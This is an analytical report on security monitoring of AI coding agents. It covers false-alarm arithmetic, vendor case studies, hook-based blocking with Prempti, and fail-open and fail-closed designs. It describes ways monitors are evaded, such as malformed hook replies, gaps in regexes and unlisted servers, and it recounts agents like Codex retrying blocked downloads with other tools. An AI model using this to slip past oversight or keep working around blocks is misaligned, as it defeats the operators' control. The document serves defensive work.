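Suppose a monitor checks *N* events, and a share *b* of them (the base rate) is malicious. The monitor flags a share *d* of the malicious events (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate). It therefore raises *b* × *d* × *N* correct alerts and (1 − *b*) × *f* × *N* false ones. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts cancels out *N*:

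`precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)`

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson illustrates Bayes' theorem with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people are so numerous that they produce most of the positive results. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

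Axelsson then imagines a network of a few dozen computers that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, about two-thirds of the alerts would be real. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% would be. The detection rate has much less influence. At the 0.001% false-positive rate, lowering detection from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alerts from about two-thirds to 58%.

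Axelsson assumed that a security officer could cope if half of all alerts were false. He considered even this optimistic, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting the alarm at that rate. He also mentioned old advice to defeat burglar alarms during normal operation, when staff are used to false alarms and respond less carefully to a real one.

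Axelsson compared published tests of real detectors with the rate his example required, about one false alarm per 100,000 events. The detectors that looked for departures from normal use had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best detector built on stored attack patterns came close to the target, as did two systems trained on records of system calls, but each of these results came from a single set of test data. Axelsson's "signature detection" includes any pattern of behaviour defined in advance as misuse, so rules like Sysdig's would count. His comparison therefore favours fixed rules over baselines, but it isn't evidence that file signatures raise fewer false alarms than rules about actions.

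More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) concluded in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the argument still held and that it was still unclear how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

### Elastic's 217,000 events a day

Elastic's hook logs contain 13 million events, or about 217,000 a day from more than 1,100 machines, a realistic volume for this calculation. The script that collected them raised no alerts, so the error rates below are assumptions. The table also assumes that one event a day is malicious and that the monitor always catches it.

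| Assumed false-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,170 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 217 | 0.46% |
| 0.01% | 22 | 4.4% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 32% |
| 0.0001% | 0.2 | 82% |

At 0.1%, the security team would receive 217 false alarms for each real one. If each took twenty minutes to dismiss, nine analysts would spend their whole working day on them. The developers would hardly notice, since each machine would produce about one false alarm every five days. A rule that seems to raise few false alarms when its author tests it on a single laptop can therefore still overwhelm the team that handles alerts for the whole company.

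Most companies probably see fewer than one malicious event a day. With one a month, the team would work through about 6,500 false alarms for each real alert. A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of real tool calls, and static scanners flagged up to half of harmless skill files.

Precision can also look far better in a test than it would be in use if the test has a larger share of malicious files. In the SkillGate test by Rui Yang and colleagues, where 9% of the files were malicious, Cisco's scanner with a language model reached a precision of 71% at its best setting. If only one file in a thousand were malicious and the scanner's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 2.4%.

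### Counting sessions instead of events

A security product can combine all the alerts from one agent session into one. If each session at Elastic had 50 events (another assumption, since Elastic doesn't publish the figure), the 217,000 daily events would come from 4,340 sessions.

This helps more when false alarms cluster in the same sessions. If each harmless event independently has a 0.1% chance of triggering an alert, a session of 50 events has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one. That would give 212 falsely flagged sessions a day, hardly fewer than the 217 separate alarms. But false alarms tend to cluster. A test suite may open a file on the sensitive list ten times in one run, for example. If the 217 alarms came in groups of ten, with each group in one session, about 22 sessions would be falsely flagged, and precision would rise from 0.46% to over 4%.

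Grouping also changes the meaning of a false-positive rate. A rate of 0.1% per session would produce only about four false alarms a day, but if errors are independent, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.002% per event to achieve it. The false-positive rates of two monitors are comparable only if they use the same unit.

Kekatos and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 29.3% per run on AgentDojo, so the rate should be applied to sessions. At that rate, 4,340 sessions a day would produce about 1,270 false alarms. Even if one session a day contained an attack and the monitor had a 70% chance of detecting it, precision would be below 0.1%. AgentDojo's agents handle email and payments, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the problem.

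Axelsson treated every ten log records as one event and admitted that this sidestepped the question of which unit to use. He suggested that a more detailed study would use different units for different attacks and detectors. For an agent, a whole session is a suitable unit for an attack that develops over many tool calls, but some sessions last for hours. If an alert covers the whole session, the analyst has to search it for the relevant minute, and a monitor that scores a session only after it ends will alert too late to prevent a theft.

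### A week of alerts at Sophos

Sophos, which sells endpoint security software, studied real alerts from AI agents in *When AI agents look like attackers*. Over seven days in June 2026, its researchers counted the behavioural rules that agents triggered on customers' Windows machines and the number of machines affected. They classified the rules by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal that each rule is meant to detect.

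Credential access made up 56.2% of the hits on Sophos's blocking rules, and execution (running suspicious commands or programs) made up 28.8%. Hits on its silent rules, which record an action without stopping it, were mostly for evading detection (38.5%) and communication resembling malware's contact with its controller (34.0%).

These figures are shares of alerts. Calculating a false-positive rate would require the number of harmless events the rules checked, which Sophos doesn't give. A hundred false alarms would be a rate of 0.01% if agents on those machines performed a million harmless actions that week, but 1% if they performed ten thousand. The credential-access share could be 56.2% in either case. The shares also don't give precision, because Sophos didn't classify every hit as harmless or malicious.

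The total number of hits is missing too, and it may be small. The published shares for the three largest groups of blocking rules would fit a total of 73 hits, with 41, 21 and 3 in those groups, but they would also fit larger totals. Sophos calls the data a first look and says the shift in what triggers its rules is not large yet.

One rule accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access hits. It blocks programs that decrypt a browser's stored credentials through Windows' Data Protection API, which lets programs encrypt data so that only the same user's account can decrypt it. Password stealers commonly decrypt stored logins and cookies because these can give them access to the victim's accounts.

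In Sophos's example, the program responsible was GStack, a popular collection of skills for coding agents. Its `/browse` skill lets an agent click through web pages in a browser. On one machine, Claude Code used the skill, which started a chain of programs ending in PowerShell, a Windows command shell. PowerShell then decrypted the browser data, presumably so the agent could use sites where the developer was already logged in.

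Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but says blocking it was correct. A benign action can still be worth blocking because the rule detects behaviour that is risky whoever performs it. The alert was a false positive by the usual definition, but if a company forbids its agents to decrypt browser logins, it correctly reported a violation. Two companies could count the same alert differently, so their published false-positive rates would not be comparable.

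Other alerts were harder to classify. On one machine, Claude Code, running with permission prompts disabled, closed the browser's processes and ran a Python script, `decrypt_wp_pass.py`, that read the browser's credential store. It also ran `cmdkey /list`, which lists the accounts in Windows Credential Manager. Sophos says this would be enough for its analysts to phone the customer. On another machine, Cursor tried to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows starts at login. The script's name suggested it belonged to a file-conversion program, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't confirm what it was for.

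### A developer's Mac at the end of July

In summer 2026, Elastic's analysts investigated a developer's Mac that had been producing alerts for several days. They had far more evidence in this case, but still could not determine what had happened.

On 20 July 2026, Elastic's endpoint software classified a VPN program as malicious, and later a second one. Commercial VPN programs often trigger this kind of alert. On 21 July, a Python script in the temporary folder triggered a behavioural rule by contacting an analytics service. The script appeared to retrieve data without sending any out. The same day, a program other than Claude Code accessed the file where Claude keeps its notes about a project, although the agent may have used that program to update them. On 22 July, the number of programs the agent started rose sharply.

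The main sequence of events took place on 23 July. Claude Code's sessions included an option that allows it to skip permission prompts. A shell under the agent repeatedly requested a login page on the internet until the page responded. It then sent a username and password, downloaded a summary and extracted a figure called "spend". A later request was also for "ads".

The login page was at an address belonging to localhost.run, a free tunnel service. A tunnel makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet without the owner having to open the laptop's firewall. The laptop connects to the tunnel provider, which publishes a web address and passes visitors' requests back over that connection. The agent's session also started a tunnel through Cloudflare, and a file for a third tunnel service, ngrok, triggered another malware alert.

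Finally, the session installed several LaunchAgents, which are settings files that tell macOS to run a program automatically. Some kept the application and its tunnels running after a logout or restart, and another ran a check every 60 seconds. Installing the LaunchAgents triggered the rule "Persistence via GenAI Tool", and the tunnel connections triggered two network rules.

Elastic considered two explanations. The developer may have built a dashboard for advertising costs with Claude's help and published it so that it could be used from elsewhere. Or somebody may have been using the agent to gain lasting access to the machine. Most of the evidence fits both:

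| Activity | If it was a dashboard | If it was an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a login page until it responds | Waits for the new tunnel to start working | Checks in with a controller |
| Sends a username and password | Tests the dashboard's login | Logs in to an exposed service |
| Opens tunnels to the laptop | Makes the dashboard available remotely | Gives an outsider a way in |
| Installs LaunchAgents | Keeps the dashboard running | Keeps the access after a restart |
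| Searches for running programs | Checks that the services are up | Looks for security software |

The advertising figures and the use of ordinary tunnel services make the dashboard explanation somewhat more plausible. The script also displayed the Russian word for "check", which could make an analyst more suspicious, but it shows little more than that somebody was using Russian. The developer's request to Claude might have settled the question, but Elastic based its account on process, file and network records, which don't include it.

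Elastic did not rule out either explanation and recommended treating such activity as high severity either way. Even if the developer did everything deliberately, a private administration page was now on the public internet, and monitoring software had recorded its password in a command line.

Unresolved cases like this one affect any count of false alarms. Suppose a team investigates 100 alerts from one rule, finds 5 attacks and 80 harmless events, and can't decide about the other 15. The rule's precision is somewhere between 5% and 20%. If analysts close every unresolved alert as harmless, they will report 5%, and any attack among the 15 will be counted as a false alarm and make the rule look too noisy.

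### Behavioural twins

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe mathematically how two different programs can leave the same record. They study AI agents that employees run without the IT department's approval. Their detector looks for these agents whether or not anyone misuses them, but the argument also applies to detecting misuse.

They divide what a monitor can observe about a program *p* into its behaviour, β(*p*), and its identity, ι(*p*). Behaviour includes which kinds of process it starts and how often it connects to the network. Identity includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if

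`β(a) = β(b)` and `ι(a) ≠ ι(b)`

If two programs behave identically, a detector that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both and must give them the same verdict. If one is an agent and the other is an ordinary script, the detector will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script. Canale and Soulis call this trivial, but such pairs are easy to make. A script that contacts Anthropic's servers every few seconds and passes commands to a shell behaves exactly like one that contacts a Python package index every few seconds and passes commands to a shell.

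The test covered 12 simulated agents and 9 harmless workloads on a Windows laptop. Three of the workloads were counterparts of simulated agents, five were common developer tasks, and one ran Git commands with a setting that pointed to an AI service. Each agent and workload ran five times, and the majority result was used.

The researchers compared four detectors. One looked for the names of known AI programs. Two used behavioural rules, which flagged a program if it had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The narrower rule applied only to interpreters such as Python and Node.js, and the broader one to any program. The fourth was their own Agent Detector, which combines behavioural evidence with a catalogue of AI tools and services.

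| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for interpreters | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary `npm install`. Outside the test workloads, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer on the same laptop.

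Agent Detector's perfect score is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it appears. Canale and Soulis corrected two of its rules after seeing errors in this test, and the tool found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. It scanned each agent seconds after the agent started, when its connections were easiest to identify. In a separate experiment, only 15 of 40 random scans found an agent with intermittent connections. The test included only nine harmless workloads, so zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 30%.

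The two behavioural rules tested were also very simple. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a better rule might use timing, since an agent usually runs a command just after receiving a model's reply. The result is strong evidence against these rules, but it doesn't show that every behavioural detector would fail on real programs.

Agent Detector separates the twins by looking up the service each one contacts in a list of 184 entries, which is close to signature matching. Like signature matching, it can miss what is not listed, and it failed to detect an agent that reached its model through an unlisted server. Canale and Soulis say the list needs maintenance like an antivirus database.

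The same approach could separate some legitimate actions from misuse. A script that sends a key to the company's own server may behave identically to one that sends it to a thief, but the destinations have different names. The approach would not help when the theft goes through a service the agent also uses legitimately, such as GitHub.

### Fifty harmless actions

In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) measured how often a monitor stops ordinary work. The monitor checks each tool call before execution. Fixed rules handle clear cases, a small classifier trained to recognise prompt injection examines others, and a separate language model judges those that need more context.

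Fokou sent tool calls for 280 attacks and 50 harmless actions straight to the monitor, without an agent. The harmless actions included reading a file, running `npm install`, sending an email and contacting an approved website. In its default configuration, the monitor blocked 277 attacks and none of the harmless actions. In its maximum-security configuration, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 (36%) of the harmless actions.

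The difference comes mainly from the classifier. The default configuration skips it for seven types of action, including writing files, sending email and making web requests, and uses the language model instead. When the classifier ran on every action, it blocked 14 harmless ones, all with the highest possible confidence. It was trained on prompt-injection text, which doesn't resemble the contents of a normal tool call. The other four false alarms came from the language model, and Fokou says they might not recur on another run.

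Whether the extra security is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions and ten are attacks. At the measured rates, switching to maximum security would stop about 0.1 more attacks but block about 3,600 more harmless actions.

The default configuration blocked 0 of 50 harmless actions, but its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. At that rate, all 50 would still pass about 5% of the time. This approximate limit is three divided by the number of trials without an error, or 3/50. An agent that takes 200 actions a day could therefore have about twelve falsely blocked. The default may also do better on these 50 cases than on new ones, because all 14 of the classifier's errors involved types of action that the default exempts from the classifier.

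By the same method, showing that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless actions without a false alarm. In the Elastic example, the rate would have to be about 0.0005% for half of all alerts to be real, and testing that would take around 650,000 harmless events. That is three days of Elastic's traffic, so a large company could run the test on its own logs, but somebody would have to investigate every alert to check whether it was false.

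### What tuning costs

Security teams reduce false alarms by tuning their rules, usually by adding exceptions. Sophos had a rule, more than five years old, that detected a way of formatting PowerShell commands that attackers used to disguise them. AI agents now write harmless commands in a similar style, so Sophos changed the rule to ignore more of them. It expects to adjust other rules for familiar agents, but would leave some alone because the actions they detect are risky no matter who performs them.

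The simplest exception is to ignore whatever a trusted agent does. Claude Code and Cursor carry their makers' digital signatures and cause a large share of the unusual shell activity on many developers' machines. But the signature remains valid when an injected instruction redirects the agent. Elastic therefore advises against automatically closing serious alerts just because Claude or Cursor appears in the process ancestry.

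Such an exception would have hidden most of the activity on the Mac. It would also have hidden an attempt by a Cursor session on another machine to extract decrypted passwords and tokens from the macOS keychain and filter them for ones that would give access to Linear, a project-management service, and to MCP servers. Elastic's endpoint controls blocked that attempt.

An exception can make a monitor miss attacks, which is hard to notice because missed attacks don't produce alerts. In the Elastic example, a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.9995% of events correctly and have no false alarms. If a team judges its tuning by the number of alerts, every exception will therefore look like an improvement. To check for missed attacks, the team could replay recorded attacks after each change and count how many the rules still detect.

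Narrower exceptions hide less malicious activity. For GStack, a company could allow PowerShell to decrypt browser data only when the process ancestry includes the genuine `/browse` program. Other programs would still trigger the alert, but an attacker who controls the agent through a hidden instruction could avoid it by having the agent use the same skill. Exceptions for destinations have a similar problem. A wildcard for GitHub's subdomains would have suppressed both a harmless alarm and the one that revealed the tj-actions compromise.

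Canale and Soulis report that an early version of their detector wrongly flagged the Git workload because the workload had inherited a setting with the address of an AI service. The corrected version ignores such inherited settings and requires an actual connection, so it can now miss an agent that uses the same setting to reach its model through an unfamiliar server.

A team can keep minor events as context instead of adding an exception, as Elastic does with the programs an AI agent starts. Many are routine, such as `git status`. Others look alarming, such as a command that prints Claude Code's own access token from the Mac's keychain, though Claude Code's documentation describes this as normal. Elastic recommends focusing on what follows, such as a tunnel or a program that survives a restart, but a theft carried out in one quick action may never produce a second event.

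Some false alarms come from missing or late information, and an exception is the wrong remedy for them. Brömme lists incomplete specifications and delayed events among the causes. For example, a rule may require approval before an agent changes a production server. If the approval reaches the monitor ten seconds after the record of the change, the monitor will flag an authorised change. Waiting a minute before raising the alert would fix this, but it would also delay alerts about unauthorised changes by a minute.

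A company can also change what its agents do instead of weakening Sophos's rule. If developers gave their agents a separate browser profile with no saved logins, browser automation would less often need to decrypt the developers' own credentials. Developers would have to log the agent in to each site it needs, though, and some would probably find that annoying enough to go back to their usual profile.

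## Should a monitor alert or block?

A false alarm takes some of an analyst's time if the monitor only sends alerts, but it stops a developer's agent in the middle of a task if the monitor blocks actions. However, an alert about real misuse may arrive after the damage is done.

| Response | What happens to the action | If it was harmless | If it was misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | It goes ahead | Almost no cost | Nobody knows until somebody searches the log |
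| Alert | It goes ahead | An analyst investigates for nothing | Somebody may limit the damage afterwards |
| Ask a person | It waits for an answer | A short interruption | It stops only if the person refuses |
| Block | It doesn't happen | The task fails or takes longer | It fails, but the agent may try another way |

An alert is enough when the harm is slow or easy to undo. If an agent installs a program that starts at every login, an analyst can often remove it the next morning. The analyst has much less time when a key is stolen. The attacker in the Trivy case used the stolen token after 19 minutes. Help Net Security reports that Sysdig found a ransomware campaign in which an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds.

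The costs can be compared with a little arithmetic. Suppose blocking a harmless action costs *C*, letting misuse through costs *H*, and a share *p* of the flagged actions are misuse (the rule's precision). Blocking is then cheaper on average than letting the actions go ahead if

`p > C / (C + H)`

If a wrong block delays a developer by 10 minutes and a stolen publishing key takes 40 hours to repair, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of misuse exceeds 10/2,410, or about 0.4%. Blocking would be worthwhile even if 99 of every 100 blocked actions were harmless. If the misuse would take only 30 minutes to undo, the threshold rises to 25%. This calculation assumes that developers tolerate the interruptions. If they respond by uninstalling the monitor, a wrong block does far more harm than a 10-minute delay.

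*H* depends on what a credential gives access to. According to Help Net Security, Sysdig's product takes this into account, so reading a key for a test environment matters less than reading one with administrator access to production.

Asking a person for approval works as a compromise only if somebody is there and pays attention. Nobody is there to ask during a nightly build, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The harness also has to support approval requests. Cisco's *Block secret exfiltration from Cursor* describes a tool that shows them inside Cursor before a shell command or MCP call. But Cursor doesn't enforce the answer "ask" at its general hook for all tools, even though it accepts it, so a monitor attached there can only allow or deny.

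### One tool call through Prempti

Prempti is an experimental tool that checks an agent's tool calls against Falco rules before they run. The Falco project introduced it on 12 May 2026, according to CNCF, which hosts the project. Prempti works with Claude Code, and its developers plan to support Codex.

Rosland (2026), in *Introducing Prempti*, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to store a file in `~/.ssh/`, the folder for SSH keys:

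1. The model requests the Write tool with the path `~/.ssh/random_number.txt`. Before writing anything, Claude Code calls Prempti's hook.
2. A program called the interceptor passes the request to Falco through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer.
3. Falco checks the request against its rules, which can refer to fields such as the tool's name, the file path and the agent's working directory.
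4. A rule against writing to sensitive paths matches, so the verdict is "deny". Other rules can produce "ask", and a call that matches neither kind goes ahead.
5. The interceptor returns the verdict to Claude Code, which cancels the write. The model receives a message that Falco blocked it because the path is sensitive.

Blocking an action before it starts leaves no half-finished work to clean up. Killing a program that is already running can leave a file or database partly changed. Sysdig's commercial product kills the program if an action gets past its first check.

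Prempti's default guardrails mode enforces its rules' verdicts, while monitor mode logs them and lets every call through. In *Introducing Prempti*, Grasso recommends starting in monitor mode and tuning the rules before enabling blocking. This is sensible because the default rules deny access to `.env` files. If an agent reads credentials about four times a day, as in Elastic's example, those rules could interrupt its legitimate work several times a day.

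A blocking rule can easily go wrong. One sample rule denies shell commands that contain `| sh`, `| bash` or `| zsh`, because attackers often have an agent download a script and pass it straight to a shell. But `| sh` also begins `| sha256sum`, so the rule would block a harmless command that passes a download to `sha256sum` to verify it. It would also miss `|bash` without a space. CNCF's longer version covers that spelling but still blocks `sha256sum`, and neither version would match if the agent saved the script to a file and ran it with a second command.

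Grasso acknowledges that Prempti checks the tool call an agent declares, not the system calls that follow. If an agent writes a malicious program in C, Falco receives the commands that compile and run it, but no record of what the program does. Prempti is also not a sandbox, and an agent may find a route that the hook doesn't cover. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* describes coverage as strongest for tools such as Read and Write, whose requests have a definite structure. To monitor what running programs do, Falco recommends adding its kernel sensor on Linux.

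### When the monitor stops working

If a monitor crashes, the harness can either let the agent's action go ahead (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). Claude Code and Cursor both normally fail open.

In Claude Code, a hook can deny a tool call by returning exit code 2 when it ends. Exit code 1, the usual code for an error, normally doesn't block the call. According to Anthropic, a security script that crashes, or that never starts because of a mistyped path, therefore lets everything through. If the script hangs, Claude Code waits ten minutes by default and then continues with its normal permission checks. Setting `onFailure` to "block" makes a hook fail closed, meaning that it blocks the call if it fails. Cursor has a similar setting called `failClosed`.

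A bug report on Cursor's forum, *beforeShellExecution hook*, shows how blocking can fail. It describes a hook that denied `git push` and quoted the blocked command in its reply. When the agent combined the push with a longer command, the quotation marks and line breaks made the reply invalid, so Cursor couldn't parse the denial and allowed the push. An attacker who can influence the agent's commands could add such characters deliberately.

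*Agent Shell hard-locks*, from July 2026, describes a hook a user had set to fail closed. An internal error in Cursor sometimes prevented the hook from starting, so Cursor blocked the agent's shell commands. The agent could still edit files, but it couldn't run the tests.

Developers of security tools disagree about which default is better. Two plug-ins documented on the same website use a scanning service called AIRS. According to *design decisions*, one allows everything when the service is unreachable, because an infrastructure fault shouldn't stop a developer's work. The other blocks by default, which *fail modes* rates higher for security and lower for availability.

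Claude Code and Cursor let a team choose whether each hook fails open or closed. A hook that only records actions, like Elastic's, should fail open, since a missing log entry does less harm than a stopped agent. A hook that guards a publishing token in a build job should probably fail closed, because the team can usually rerun a failed build.

Grasso doesn't explain what Prempti does if Falco stops. If Prempti's hook failed, Claude Code would continue by default. If only Falco had stopped, the result would depend on how the interceptor handled the missing answer. Such failures matter for security as well as reliability, because Prempti runs under the developer's own account and a program that the agent starts might be able to shut it down. Falco provides a health check that sends an artificial event through the system and expects the verdict "allow". A monitor that allowed everything would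 also pass, so a team should also test an action that the rules forbid.

### Codex looks for another way

Even when a block works, the agent may simply try another method. In June 2026, Sophos recorded Codex trying to download a Python installer from the official site, python.org, on a customer's Windows machine.

| Time | What Codex tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | Download with `certutil` | Blocked |
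| 06:47:36 | The same download, saved to a different path | Blocked |
| 06:57:44 | Several more variations with `certutil` | Blocked |
| 06:57:47 | The same download with `bitsadmin` | Blocked by a different rule |

`certutil` manages security certificates and `bitsadmin` manages background transfers. Both come with Windows and can download files, so attackers often use them to fetch malware without bringing their own tools. The rules were reasonable even though this download was harmless. Sophos points out that switching tools after a block used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script. Harmless agents now do it routinely, so it is weaker evidence of an attack.

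Each block stopped one method but didn't change Codex's goal, so adding rules helps only until the agent finds a method that no rule covers. Sophos also had a rule for the second tool, but the download would have succeeded if Codex had found a third tool without one.

Explaining the denial might have ended the attempts sooner. Claude Code and Cursor can both pass a hook's reason for a denial to the model. Rosland reports that agents adapt when Prempti gives them a reason, but provides only an example message and no measurements. Knowing the reason could also help a misdirected agent choose a method that the rule misses. Offering an approved alternative, such as the address of the company's own copy of the installer, would give an agent that hasn't been misdirected less reason to keep looking for a workaround.

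A hook can also supply the alternative itself by changing the command before it runs. An example in Cursor's documentation replaces `npm install` with `npm ci`, which installs the exact package versions recorded in the project. The agent still gets its packages, with less chance of picking up an unexpected new release.

Anthropic recommends writing the text that a hook adds to the conversation as factual statements rather than commands, because Claude may mistake a command for prompt injection and report it to the user instead of following it.

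### Limits on credentials

In *AI Agent Threat Response*, Dwayne McDaniel (2026) argues that detection comes too late unless the organisation has already limited the agent's credentials. An agent with a valid key can look normal until the sequence of its actions becomes suspicious, and by then it may have used the key. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and managing exposed secrets. In one wave of a credential-stealing campaign called Shai-Hulud, GitGuardian found more than ten secrets on 44% of the compromised machines.

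McDaniel recommends listing every agent and MCP server, removing exposed credentials, and planting honeytokens before relying on runtime detection. A honeytoken is a fake credential that gives access to nothing and triggers an alert when someone tries to use it. No legitimate task needs it, so it should produce very few false alarms, but it detects only thieves who try to use it.

The claim that detection is too late is convincing for monitors that only send alerts, but weaker for monitors that block. In McDaniel's own example, an agent reads an `.env` file, extracts a credential and sends a web request. Blocking the request would prevent the leak even though the agent already had the credential. But if the agent's first use of a credential is to delete a production database, the monitor has to classify that one command as misuse before it runs.

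Limiting credentials isn't enough either, because an agent can misuse the access it needs for its job. The documentation bot that added hidden code to a page used only its normal tools, and a release job needs a publishing token to publish anything. McDaniel accepts that organisations still need runtime detection for manipulation they can't predict. Help Net Security reports that Sysdig's product can stop risky actions before they complete. The companies disagree mostly about what to do first, and each recommends what it sells.

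### A division of labour

Signatures are best for artefacts already known to be malicious. An exact match on a file hash or a domain is rarely wrong, so the check can block the file or connection before it does harm. Text patterns flagged many harmless skill files, so a match on one is a better reason to inspect a file than to block it.

Restricted permissions should limit the damage when no detector recognises an attack. They don't depend on judging the agent's intentions correctly, because a token that can read only one repository can't delete another, whatever the agent is trying to do. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's permission system over a hook's command filter for firm limits, since the filter can't always identify which commands a line of shell code will run. *Prempti*, a post on Sysdig's community forum, recommends using the tool it describes alongside a sandbox and minimal permissions.

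Behavioural rules are needed for new attacks and for misuse of permissions the agent needs. These are the hardest cases to judge, so a new rule should begin by recording or alerting, as in Prempti's monitor mode or Harden-Runner's audit mode. Operators can then see from the log how much legitimate work the rule would have stopped. Blocking is justified when normal work almost never requires the action and the harm would be immediate, as when a package's install script opens an SSH key. If the action is sometimes legitimate and the developer is present, asking for approval is reasonable, provided the requests are rare enough that the developer still reads them.

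In the Nx attack, no list of malicious packages could have included the new versions when the attackers first published them. A behavioural rule could have blocked the install script when it launched Claude Code with permission prompts disabled. If that rule had failed, a GitHub token restricted to one repository would have kept the attackers from publishing the victim's other private repositories. Once researchers had identified the malicious versions, a version check could have blocked further installs.
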